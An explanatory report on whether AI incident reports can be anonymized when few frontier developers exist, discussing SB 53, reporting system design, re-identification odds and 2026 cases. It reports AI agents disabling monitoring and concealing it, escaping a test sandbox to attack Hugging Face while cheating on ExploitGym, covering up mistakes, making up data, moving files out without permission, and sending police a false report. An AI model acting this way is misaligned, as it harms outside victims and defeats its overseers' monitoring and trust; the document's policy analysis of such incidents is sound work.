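# Anonymizing AI incident reports when only a few companies build frontier models

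## Who files AI incident reports, and whose identity is at stake

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused or could have caused harm. Companies, their employees, users and outsiders send these reports to government bodies, industry exchanges or public databases, mainly to help others prevent similar events. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have had reporting systems for decades. Some of those systems withhold the reporter's name from readers because people who fear punishment or embarrassment tend to keep quiet.

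Anonymity is harder to preserve in reports about frontier AI than in aviation, where a pilot who reports a mistake is one of a great many pilots. Only a few companies, usually called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and each has its own products, testing partners and release dates. A reader who follows the industry may recognize the company behind a report even with its name removed.

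### What counts as an incident

Wei and Heim (2025) observed in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that researchers had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident by July 2025. Wei and Heim define it broadly as an event that either did real-world harm (a harm event) or could have but did not (a near miss). Their example of a near miss is a political deepfake that an AI system makes for a user and that social media platforms remove before it spreads. Their example of a harm event is a cyberweapon that an AI system produces and attackers deploy. Harm includes damage to property and the environment and violations of rights. An incident can happen inside the company, during training or testing, before anyone outside has used the model.

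Wei and Heim distinguish incidents from what they call issues. A model with a dangerous capability is an issue, and so is the public release of that model, but nothing has happened yet in either case. Outside testers can find an issue by probing the model. An incident becomes visible only after the system has acted on something, and the evidence is often in the company's own records.

Near misses probably make up most of the events worth learning from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody knows whether the proportions are similar for AI incidents.

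### The path of one report

California has the most concrete reporting duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to a law firm's summary, National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The statute (unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires every frontier developer to report any "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority may be a police force or a public safety agency, and need not be the Office of Emergency Services.

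Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm. The law reserves the term for risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon.
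- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can cover a near miss. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists an amendment to the bill that narrows certain categories to incidents that result in harm. Reporting most near misses is therefore voluntary.

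In an invented case, a company discovers that one of its models, while doing routine coding work for the company's own engineers, has switched off the software that monitors it and concealed the fact. The company concludes that the event meets the deception test and files within the 15 days. The state's reporting mechanism has to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The company may amend the report later, when its engineers know more.

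The Office of Emergency Services must review the report. (It also takes reports from the public but need not review them.) The Office or the state's Attorney General may then send the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

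That list of recipients omits other developers, although they run similar models and could use the warning. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed including them through a scheme in which a developer receives safety information from the others only if it contributes its own. This gives developers a reason to join and prevents free-riding. In the invented case, a competitor would learn how the model disabled its monitor, but only government would receive details of the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Independent experts in universities and civil society would receive roughly the same information as the competitor.

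The public has the least access to incident reports. SB 53 exempts them from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain a company's filing with a records request. From 2027, the Office is to produce an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents.

### How many frontier developers there are

SB 53 sets thresholds but names no companies, so counting the companies it covers requires public information about their models. Kolt and colleagues listed OpenAI (GPT-4), Anthropic (Claude 3), Meta (Llama 2) and Google (Gemini) among the leading developers in 2024. xAI now belongs in this group too, because Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the computation used to train xAI's Grok-3 exceeded SB 53's threshold.

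It is much less clear which other companies belong to the group. A commentary on the legal news site JD Supra remarked that few companies had publicly disclosed where they stand on the compute threshold, so companies beyond those five may have crossed it without announcing it.

The count also depends on the definition. Under the first of SB 53's two thresholds, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, even if it never releases the model or earns money from it. The total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, so a company can pass the threshold by training an existing model further.

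Under the second threshold, a frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue is included, a small laboratory controlled by a rich parent company counts as large, while an independent start-up with an equally powerful model and few customers does not.

The two thresholds create two groups of companies with different duties. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, though according to the law firm's summary, the civil penalty for failing to do so, up to $1 million per violation, applies to large developers. Only large developers must also send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. Someone trying to identify the source of an unsigned incident report therefore has to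 consider every company above the compute threshold, but only the large developers if the document is an unsigned summary.

A broader definition of a frontier developer increases the number of organizations that could have filed an unsigned report. Kolt and colleagues wanted all developers of frontier models to take part, including organizations in academia and civil society as well as industry. One of their examples is EleutherAI, which releases its model weights publicly. California's definitions may also change. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company falls under them. Being able to verify this would help enforcement, but it would also give readers of an unsigned report a reliable list of the companies that might have filed it.

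### Open, confidential and anonymous reports

Wei and Heim sort reporting systems by who knows the reporter's identity. In an open system, everyone who receives the information knows who reported it, as when a company publishes an account of a failure under its own name. In a confidential system, only some trusted actors know. California's system is confidential. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports "confidentially". In an anonymous system, only the reporter knows, as when an employee sends a regulator an unsigned message from a throwaway account.

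Their typology treats "anonymous" and "de-identified" as one category, but the difference matters for AI. An anonymous report reaches the receiving body without a name. To de-identify a report, the receiving body removes names and other identifying details before passing it on, as NASA does with the reports it collects from pilots. In the invented case, the Office of Emergency Services would de-identify the report if it deleted the names of the company and the model before showing it to anyone else. The report would still be confidential rather than anonymous, since the Office would know who had filed it.

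Two more terms describe what can go wrong at that point. An indirect identifier is a detail that names nobody but reduces the number of possible sources, such as an incident date in a week when only one company was testing a new model. The anonymity set is the group of companies or people who, as far as a reader can tell, could be the source. A record that mentions only "a frontier developer" could come from any of the few companies that build frontier models. If it also mentions a product feature that only two of them offer, the anonymity set shrinks to those two.

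A company that is legally required to file can hardly be anonymous in Wei and Heim's sense, because it has to be able to show that it filed. They find that most mandatory systems for organizations are open or confidential. They also object to anonymity on practical grounds, because investigators cannot ask an unknown reporter follow-up questions and the report may be less reliable.

### Three parties, with different people to fear

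The company that files has the most potential readers to worry about. Competitors could exploit technical details in a report, the public could think worse of the company, injured people could use the report in a lawsuit, and a regulator could open an enforcement case. Under SB 53, the regulator learns the company's name in any event, but the public-records exemption keeps the filing from journalists and rivals who might request it. The law's section on incident reports has no rule on whether a court can order a company to give its report to the other side in a lawsuit. Wei and Heim list this among the questions that lawmakers should settle in advance.

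An employee who files mainly needs protection from the employer. According to Wei and Heim, fear of identification and reprisal is a primary reason individuals do not report, and it persists even in anonymous systems. SB 53 forbids retaliation against "covered employees" who disclose catastrophic risks or violations of the law, and lets them sue. National Law Review says these are the employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors lost this protection while the bill was in the legislature, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The law firm ZwillGen says the law also provides for internal channels for covered employees to raise concerns anonymously.

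Hiding the company's name does not protect this employee. Whichever names the Office deletes, the employer will recognize its own incident and ask who on the staff knew about it. If one small team discovered the failure, the anonymity set may be four or five colleagues.

The remaining group is the people whose words or data are in the incident records. They are users who typed something into a chatbot and third parties whose emails or files an AI agent opened during a task. They do not file the report and may never learn that it exists. An agent log, which records what the agent read, reasoned, wrote and did, can contain a good deal about people who have never used the system. Users and third parties alike may need protection from every later reader, including the developer's competitors, the police, lawyers in an unrelated dispute and, if the incident happened at work, their own employers.

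Wei and Heim's three levels do not cover these people, because the scale measures only what others know about the reporter, and a perfectly anonymous report can still quote a user by name. SB 53 does not require logs, and a short statement may contain nothing personal. But near-miss reports are of little use without background, and Wei and Heim's examples of useful background are information about the user and the exchanges between users and systems. The statute does not include individuals' privacy among the risks that California's officials must consider when deciding whether to send a report on.

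### Early proposals to hide the source

Of these three parties, early proposals for AI incident reporting aimed to protect the company. In 2020 a group of researchers argued that organizations rarely share their failures because the one that speaks up gets bad publicity while everyone else benefits. They suggested that a neutral third party collect incidents under a non-disclosure agreement and conceal which organization each one came from, so that others could learn from the incidents without blaming the organizations involved.

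Kolt and colleagues took up the idea in 2024, citing that earlier work. They proposed de-identifying damaging information so that nobody could attribute it to a particular developer, but warned that this may be hard because a reader may infer the developer from the evaluations it ran. A report that describes an unusual safety test can therefore identify the company. They thought anonymization was more suitable for reports shared with other developers and outside experts, and wanted government bodies with reliable information security to receive the version with names.

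## Why companies want anonymity, and the case for naming them

### The argument for anonymity

The case for leaving a company's name off its incident reports is that anonymity should lead companies to report more. When a model misbehaves during an internal test, the evidence is in the developer's own logs, so nobody else can learn from the incident unless the developer reports it. Reporting takes engineers' time, may reveal technical secrets and may bring bad publicity or a lawsuit. The reporting company bears these burdens alone, while every other developer benefits from the warning. Naming the company adds to its risk, because customers, journalists and prosecutors then know whom to pursue. If the body that receives the reports hides the name, that added risk disappears.

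Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, add that a developer has even less reason to share its failures if it cannot trust its competitors to share theirs. They thought the law might one day require sharing. Until then, they favored the early idea of a neutral third party, which in their version would take anonymous disclosures through a secure portal and follow transparent procedures.

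Hiding a company's name removes only one of its reasons not to report. A useful report might still take two weeks of engineering time, or show rivals how the company trains its models. Full anonymity also makes free-riding harder to spot, because nobody can tell which companies have reported. Kolt and colleagues proposed an exchange in which a developer receives warnings only if it contributes its own, and that depends on someone keeping track of the contributors.

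California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI gives one measure of how much a developer can know about incidents that outsiders don't. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then. That leaves more than 50 unpublished incidents, though IBTimes UK points out that they were not necessarily attacks. The total is also higher than the number that outside researchers had found on their own, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

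The developer's advantage is much smaller once an incident reaches someone else's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The state reports that, by OpenAI's own account, OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it days later. The argument for anonymity is therefore strongest for near misses inside a company and fairly weak for incidents with an outside victim.

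### Evidence that fear of exposure stops people from reporting

Most of the research on this subject is about individuals, and it finds that fear of reprisal keeps many of them from reporting. Wei and Heim cite studies by Weissman and colleagues (2005) and by Wolf and Hughes (2008) showing that when a government requires an organization to file reports without anonymity, people also become afraid to report internally. An AI engineer might then say nothing to her own safety team, because she knows that whatever she tells them will go to the government. Wei and Heim also cite evidence that a lack of confidentiality may change which kinds of incident people report, so a regulator could receive many reports and still get a misleading picture of what goes wrong.

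That reasoning does not easily extend to companies. An employee decides alone whether to report a mistake and may lose her job for it. In a company, lawyers and executives make the decision after considering lawsuits, customers and competitors, and the company may be legally required to report anyway. Wei and Heim found little literature on anonymity in reporting mandates for companies. They say only that organizations afraid of legal or competitive consequences may need extra assurances before joining a reporting system meant for learning, and that AI companies may be among them.

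American railroads provide a rough test of whether confidentiality gets companies to report. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential system for reporting close calls, modeled on aviation's, and had NASA run it. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 railroad companies took part, and that some of those later withdrew because they thought the system ineffective. Confidentiality was evidently not enough to make the rest join. The aviation system has received more than two million reports since 1975, but it both removes names and limits the use of reports to punish people, so we can't tell from its success how much removing names contributed. Its reports also come from individuals such as pilots, who have more to fear from punishment than an airline does from another report in a database.

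Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be easier to recruit than railroads. Competition discourages developers from volunteering information, and they have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data, which others may need in order to learn from an incident. That reluctance would remain even if companies were never named.

### Legal and political consequences of the 2026 disclosures

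Before 2026, the legal risk of reporting incidents was largely a matter of opinion. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said that incident reporting could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, expected a well-designed system to reduce that risk. She argued that a company in court has to show it acted reasonably, and that a record of reporting incidents and learning from them would help.

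The Hugging Face attack and the disclosures that followed it tested both forecasts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive and unfair business practices, opened a probe in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It publicly acknowledged the probe on September 30 and sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents two weeks later. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Axios reporting cited in Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. As of November 4, it had given no date for that testimony and had announced no formal action against either company.

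News of the demand for testimony came out on the day Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. Lawyers list even unlikely risks in such documents, so the warning is weak evidence of how large the cost will be.

Anonymous reporting probably would not have spared either company from the FTC's probe. An FTC official described the probe as industry-wide, and Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, placed it amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. Because there are only a few frontier developers, an agency questioning the whole industry would contact them whether or not their names were on any incident reports.

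California's case bears more directly on the fear of exposure. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into its security incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On November 16 he sued, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He wants an injunction and penalties of $2,500 against each of two defendants for every violation he can prove. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had tested the allegations when he filed. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that he repeated them in his newsletter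 the following Sunday and mentions no ruling.

Much of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. As the Associated Press reports, he cites the company's October announcement that agents deployed inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, which is close to the invented case of the coding model that switched off its monitor. He also cites OpenAI research from a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta also made public the figure of more than 80 losses of control, which came from what OpenAI had told the state. A lawyer at a rival company could reasonably conclude that a company that is candid, even only with an official, gives the other side evidence.

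The same lawyer would also see risks in staying silent. Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by withholding details of incidents it knows about. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. NPR also reports an allegation that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI may be penalized both for what it disclosed and for what it withheld, and nobody can say which will hurt it more until a court rules.

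OpenAI's defense is much as Jeanmarie predicted. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson points to an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack to understand and address what its models had done. The spokesperson also says the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Avin and colleagues would expect that complaint from a company that shares more than its competitors do. But OpenAI also had the most notorious incident, and at least eight states were already suing it over harm to ChatGPT users, especially children. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems broke into places they should not have, and Anthropic faces the FTC's questions too. An observer therefore cannot easily tell how much of OpenAI's legal trouble comes from disclosing its conduct rather than from the conduct itself.

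The political consequences have affected the whole industry. In the same week as the lawsuit, a panel of experts convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that developers report more kinds of safety incidents, and report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel also wants state officials to be able to order an emergency shutdown of dangerous systems. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on both reporting and shutdown powers. Infobae reports that a federal task force created by President Trump has told all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately.

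A company cannot avoid these consequences by hiding its name. If California adopts the shorter deadline, it will apply to developers that never had an incident as well as to OpenAI. A rival's anonymous report may even hurt a company more than one that names the rival, because lawmakers and customers who cannot tell whose model failed may distrust every model.

### Companies that disclosed under their own names

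AI developers publicly disclosed several incidents in 2026, which suggests that exposure deters them less than the argument for anonymity implies. OpenAI published detailed technical reports on the Hugging Face attack. On September 16, according to Mother Jones, it also described six instances of "unexpected or concerning behavior" by its models and promised to report and investigate future misalignment, meaning cases where a system acts against what people intended. According to Infobae, Anthropic disclosed in the autumn that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide.

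In several of these cases, however, somebody outside the company already knew part of what had happened. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, five days before OpenAI announced its role. The Philadelphia police had received the false report in July. OpenAI's agents had also interacted with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites, and staff there could in principle have found traces of the visits. A company benefits from giving its own account when a victim or a journalist may publish first, so its disclosure is weak evidence of what it would volunteer if nobody else knew.

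OpenAI's six instances in September are better evidence. They included models covering up mistakes, making up data or moving files onto the open internet without permission, and Mother Jones mentions no outside victim who had forced the company to disclose them. Evidently, a developer will sometimes publish minor failures under its own name. But OpenAI did so two months after the Hugging Face attack, when it had an unusually strong interest in looking open. It is uncertain whether OpenAI or any other developer would do the same in a quiet year. At the end of 2025, before the attack, only three of 13 companies in a Stanford University study regularly reported incidents, according to the news site CalMatters.

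Mother Jones relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. Most were not public, and Axios's sources knew of no tangible harm from them. Only a few dozen cases have been published, but we can't infer from this gap how many reports companies withheld for fear of exposure. Companies provoke much of this behavior on purpose in safety tests, and SB 53 excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke. Some of the unpublished cases may be valuable near misses, and many are probably routine test results.

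### Who needs to know whose system failed

The case for naming companies depends on who would use the name. A regulator needs it to inspect the company, ask follow-up questions and impose penalties. A victim needs it to repair the damage or seek compensation. A buyer needs it to choose between products. For example, a hospital deciding which company's agents to let into its records would want to know whose agents had disabled a monitor.

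Even if the developer's name isn't published, the regulator has it in a confidential system, and the developer can write privately to the people its model has harmed. OpenAI told CBS News that it had notified the organizations its agents affected. Private notice works only if the developer can identify the people harmed. In the Bloomberg Government article, Ben Colman, who runs a deepfake detection company, said that when companies don't have to announce a cybersecurity breach, only the hackers know about it until consumers' information turns up on the dark web and they find out.

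A confidential system leaves buyers out. CalMatters points out that the public will not learn from California's anonymized annual summary which models were involved. Sean McGregor, who started the public AI Incident Database, argues that withholding this information also hurts careful companies. He told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible. He compares AI with aviation, where customers trust the industry more because the government records accidents and knows how safe flying is per mile.

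McGregor's comparison requires accident rates, but incident reports alone give counts. A company with a hundred times as many users as another will probably have more incidents even if their standards are the same. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will also find more than one that does not look, so a regulator that published bare counts by company would reward whoever had searched least. Without comparable figures from OpenAI's rivals, a buyer cannot tell how much of OpenAI's figure of more than 80 is due to poor control and how much to a thorough review.

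The best numbers on the benefits of reporting come from data breaches. Kesari (2023), whose results Wei and Heim describe, found that state laws requiring companies to report breaches to the state attorney general reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Companies possibly took more care when they knew an enforcer would hear of a breach. This supports giving the company's name to a regulator, but it doesn't show that publishing the name would add anything. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of theft, and frontier developers are a much smaller and less typical group than all the companies that hold personal data.

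Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their reporting rules, so companies did not report breaches even when thieves had taken the key along with the data. Kesari also found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Loopholes may matter as much as naming for a law like SB 53, whose categories are narrow, because a company could avoid reporting an event at all by arguing that it falls outside the definition.

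The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, goes further and publishes crashes of automated vehicles by company. Few companies run such vehicles, just as few build frontier models, so the agency has chosen openness in a concentrated industry. It has two advantages that an AI regulator would lack. A crash on a public street usually leaves witnesses and a damaged vehicle that can be traced to its operator, whereas a model's misconduct in a test may leave no evidence outside the company. The agency also doesn't depend on companies' goodwill, because they have to report. Even so, companies that must report may not be candid. Wei and Heim recount how car manufacturers used the same agency's unclear rules on safety defects to avoid handing over documents. They denied that defects existed or that the problems concerned safety, and one manufacturer later recalled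 its cars for the faults the agency had identified.

### Separate channels for learning and accountability

Wei and Heim propose addressing this conflict with more than one reporting system. They found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. People volunteer little information to an agency that may fine them for it. One system could therefore collect voluntary reports for learning and protect the companies that file them, while another could take complaints from the public and give regulators grounds to audit a company. Jeanmarie suggests dividing reports by severity, requiring them for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and similar events, and keeping them voluntary for near misses and operational failures.

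That division fits much of the evidence. Serious harm tends to have victims and witnesses, so a government can require the developer to report under its own name and has some chance of catching one that does not. A near miss inside a company may have no witnesses, so the government depends on the company's willingness to report it. Wei and Heim also find agreement among researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, since it caused no harm.

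It is hard to keep the channels apart when one company supplies both. Bonta cited OpenAI's report about disabled monitoring in the same lawsuit as the attack on Hugging Face, as evidence that OpenAI's systems endanger the public. A prosecutor who wants to prove a pattern of carelessness will look for near misses. OpenAI had published that report, but a private channel would not by itself have kept the facts from Bonta, because prosecutors can subpoena the records behind a report. The FTC's October demands covered documents on safety incidents whether or not the companies had reported those incidents.

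The FTC's probe may also reach outside investigators. The FTC official who described it said that it included METR, the independent research group that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used to analyze incidents with their agents, and CBS News reports that the FTC plans to subpoena third-party organizations. A company deciding whether to show its logs to an outside expert has to consider that the expert may later have to hand them over.

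California has not formally separated reporting for learning from reporting for enforcement. The Attorney General who sued OpenAI may also pass on developers' confidential reports under SB 53. Separate forms or mailboxes would not change that. Before a developer could treat the learning channel as safe, the law would need to limit what an enforcer may do with its report, for example by granting immunity to those who report.

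## Why removing names does not hide a frontier developer

Deleting a company's name from an incident report protects the company only if readers can't work out the name from what remains. This depends on how many companies could have filed the report and what published material readers can compare it with.

### Anonymity as the size of a group

The simplest measure of anonymity is the size of the anonymity set. If five companies could have filed a report and a reader knows nothing else, a guess has a one in five chance of being right.

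Information theory measures the same thing in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the remaining candidates in half. Singling out one of N equally likely candidates takes log2(N) bits, or 2.3 bits for five companies. A reader could identify the company with two or three well-chosen questions, such as whether it owns a search engine. The United States has more than 800,000 licensed pilots, counting students, and log2(800,000) is 19.6, so identifying one pilot takes about twenty questions.

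The exact number of pilots hardly matters, because doubling a group adds only one bit. The figure slightly overstates a pilot's anonymity, since a report that mentions an airliner and an airport rules out student pilots and most private pilots. But even if only 2,000 pilots could have written the report, the reader would still need about 11 bits to identify which one did.

A rival developer knows that it didn't file the report, so it starts with four candidates, or two bits of uncertainty. The exchange that Kolt and colleagues proposed would send incident descriptions to other developers, who start with the fewest candidates of any readers and probably know the most about how their competitors' models behave.

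### How clues combine

Most details in a report don't rule out any company, but they fit some companies better than others. A careful reader uses each detail to adjust the odds that a particular company is the source. Under Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies those odds by the probability of seeing the detail if that company filed the report, divided by the probability of seeing it if another company did.

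If five companies are equally likely to have filed a report, the odds that company A filed it are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The report mentions that the model had been working unattended for several days. Company A sells agents for long tasks, so this detail is three times as likely in a report from A as in one from any of the others. The odds become 3 to 4, and the probability rises to 3/7, or 43%. The report also mentions that outside testers had spent a month with the model. If that detail is five times as likely for A, and independent of the first, the odds become 15 to 4 and the probability 15/19, or 79%. Neither detail names A, and any of the other four companies could truthfully have included both.

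The same two clues reveal much less in a larger group:

| Candidates at the start | Bits needed to single one out | Chance it is A, before any clue | After the first clue | After both clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 20% | 43% | 79% |
| 20 | 4.3 | 5% | 14% | 44% |
| 800,000 | 19.6 | 0.0001% | 0.0004% | 0.002% |

A reader can also measure the remaining uncertainty in bits. With five companies, it falls from 2.3 bits to 2.1 after the first clue and to 1.2 after the second. The reader is then about as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely companies, although all five are still possible.

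Real clues are often not independent. If company A's agents work for days and A therefore hires outside testers for a month, the two remarks partly overlap as evidence, and multiplying 3 by 5 counts the overlap twice. If the second remark follows entirely from the first, it adds nothing and the probability stays at 43%.

In practice, the starting odds also won't be equal, because some companies will file more reports than others. If A files half of all reports, its odds start at 1 to 1, and the same two clues raise the probability that a report is A's to 94%. The company that reports most is therefore the easiest to identify, which is a problem for a system meant to encourage reporting.

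### What an incident report gives away

Most of the useful parts of an incident report are indirect identifiers. Six kinds are common, and outsiders can compare each of them with public information. This information often comes from a system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and how it was tested.

| Detail in the report | How it narrows the group | Where a reader can look it up |
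|---|---|---|
| Date | Perhaps only one company was testing a new model that week | Release announcements, press reports |
| Model features | Only some companies offer the feature | System cards, product pages |
| Safety-test design | Developers build many of their own tests | System cards, research papers |
| Outside evaluator | An evaluator works with only some developers | System cards, the evaluator's own publications |
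| Scale | Few companies run that many agents or serve that many users | Press reports, victims' statements |
| Victim | The victim may have published its own account | Victims' statements, the AI Incident Database |

California's SB 53 requires very little information in an incident report, but it does require the date. Removing the date from copies for other readers may not help much, because a developer must file within 15 days of discovering the incident. Anyone who learns when the state received the report can place the discovery within about two weeks.

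A report that engineers could learn from would contain much more. Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to keep records of the actors involved in each incident, its causes and the response to it. They also wanted the results of safety evaluations, with the underlying code and data. A competitor who reads another company's test code may recognize both the test and the programming habits.

Vocabulary can also identify a company. Developers have their own names for their safety rules. OpenAI has a "Preparedness Framework", and Anthropic sorts its models by "AI Safety Levels". If an engineer writes that a model had reached a certain AI Safety Level, readers can guess that the report came from Anthropic. An editor can easily replace the term with a plain description, but the description may still follow the structure of one company's policy.

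SB 53 adds to the public material that readers can match against an incident report. Before developers deploy a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a summary of its features and risks, much like a system card, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Large developers must also publish their rules for managing catastrophic risk and review them every year. Even if the state deleted a model's name from an incident report, readers could compare the report with the detailed description of the model on the developer's website.

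The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of AI harm. According to Kolt and colleagues, it held more than 2,000 reports in 2024, all about tangible harm from AI systems in public use. It did not track near misses, so a reader would probably find nothing there about a model that misbehaved inside a company's own test.

### Five days without a name

For five days in July 2026, the public had something close to an anonymous report about a frontier developer. Hugging Face published a notice of a break-in to its systems on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its own agents had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

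The notice contained several indirect identifiers. It listed more than 17,000 recorded events over a weekend. Hugging Face also wrote that the agents in the attack appeared to run on an "agentic security-research harness" (quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI*, 2026), the kind of program researchers use to run AI agents on security tasks. Hugging Face added that it did not know which model was involved.

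The notice gave no exact date for the break-in, but a reader could work one out. Marginal Revolution's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), a post on an economics blog, concluded from the phrases "earlier this week" and "over a weekend" that the intrusion had begun around Saturday, July 11, and that Hugging Face had noticed it on about July 13 or 14. Press reports later gave July 11 as the date of the attack.

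Before OpenAI's announcement, the same author had wrongly assumed that a state was behind the attack, perhaps China or Russia testing defenses. According to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026), Hugging Face thought the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safety rules disabled, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The day before the announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, still referred to "the initiating humans" in an interview for Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026), although nobody had ordered the attack.

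The press coverage from before July 21 names no laboratory as a suspect, though someone outside OpenAI may have guessed it was responsible during those five days, either privately or in a forgotten post. Sims (2026) writes in *OpenAI says its AI models went rogue and hacked another company* that nobody, including Hugging Face, knew whose AI it was. This counts against any claim that readers will always identify an unnamed developer.

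Readers of Hugging Face's report could not identify the developer mainly because the attacker could have been anyone running an open-weight model, such as a government, a criminal gang or a bored student. That left thousands of possible attackers. Hugging Face, as the victim, could not tell its readers that the attack had come from a frontier developer's test. Readers of a report filed under SB 53 do know that a frontier developer was involved, because only frontier developers have to file. That narrows the group from thousands to a handful before they read any details.

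The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises for AI agents. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, points out that a paper about ExploitGym had been public since May 11. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had helped to run the exercises, and the paper lists scores by model. If a report had mentioned ExploitGym without naming the developer, readers would have suspected those three first, though any other developer could have started using the test after May.

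Hugging Face also had a clue that it did not publish at first. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf told the *Wall Street Journal* that the intruder had been browsing cybersecurity datasets and not looking for anything a human thief could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. That behavior is odd for a criminal but natural for a model looking for the answers to a security test. On July 16, someone who combined Wolf's observation with the May paper might have identified the right three companies. The connection is easier to see in hindsight, though, and Hugging Face's own staff had the clue and did not draw that conclusion.

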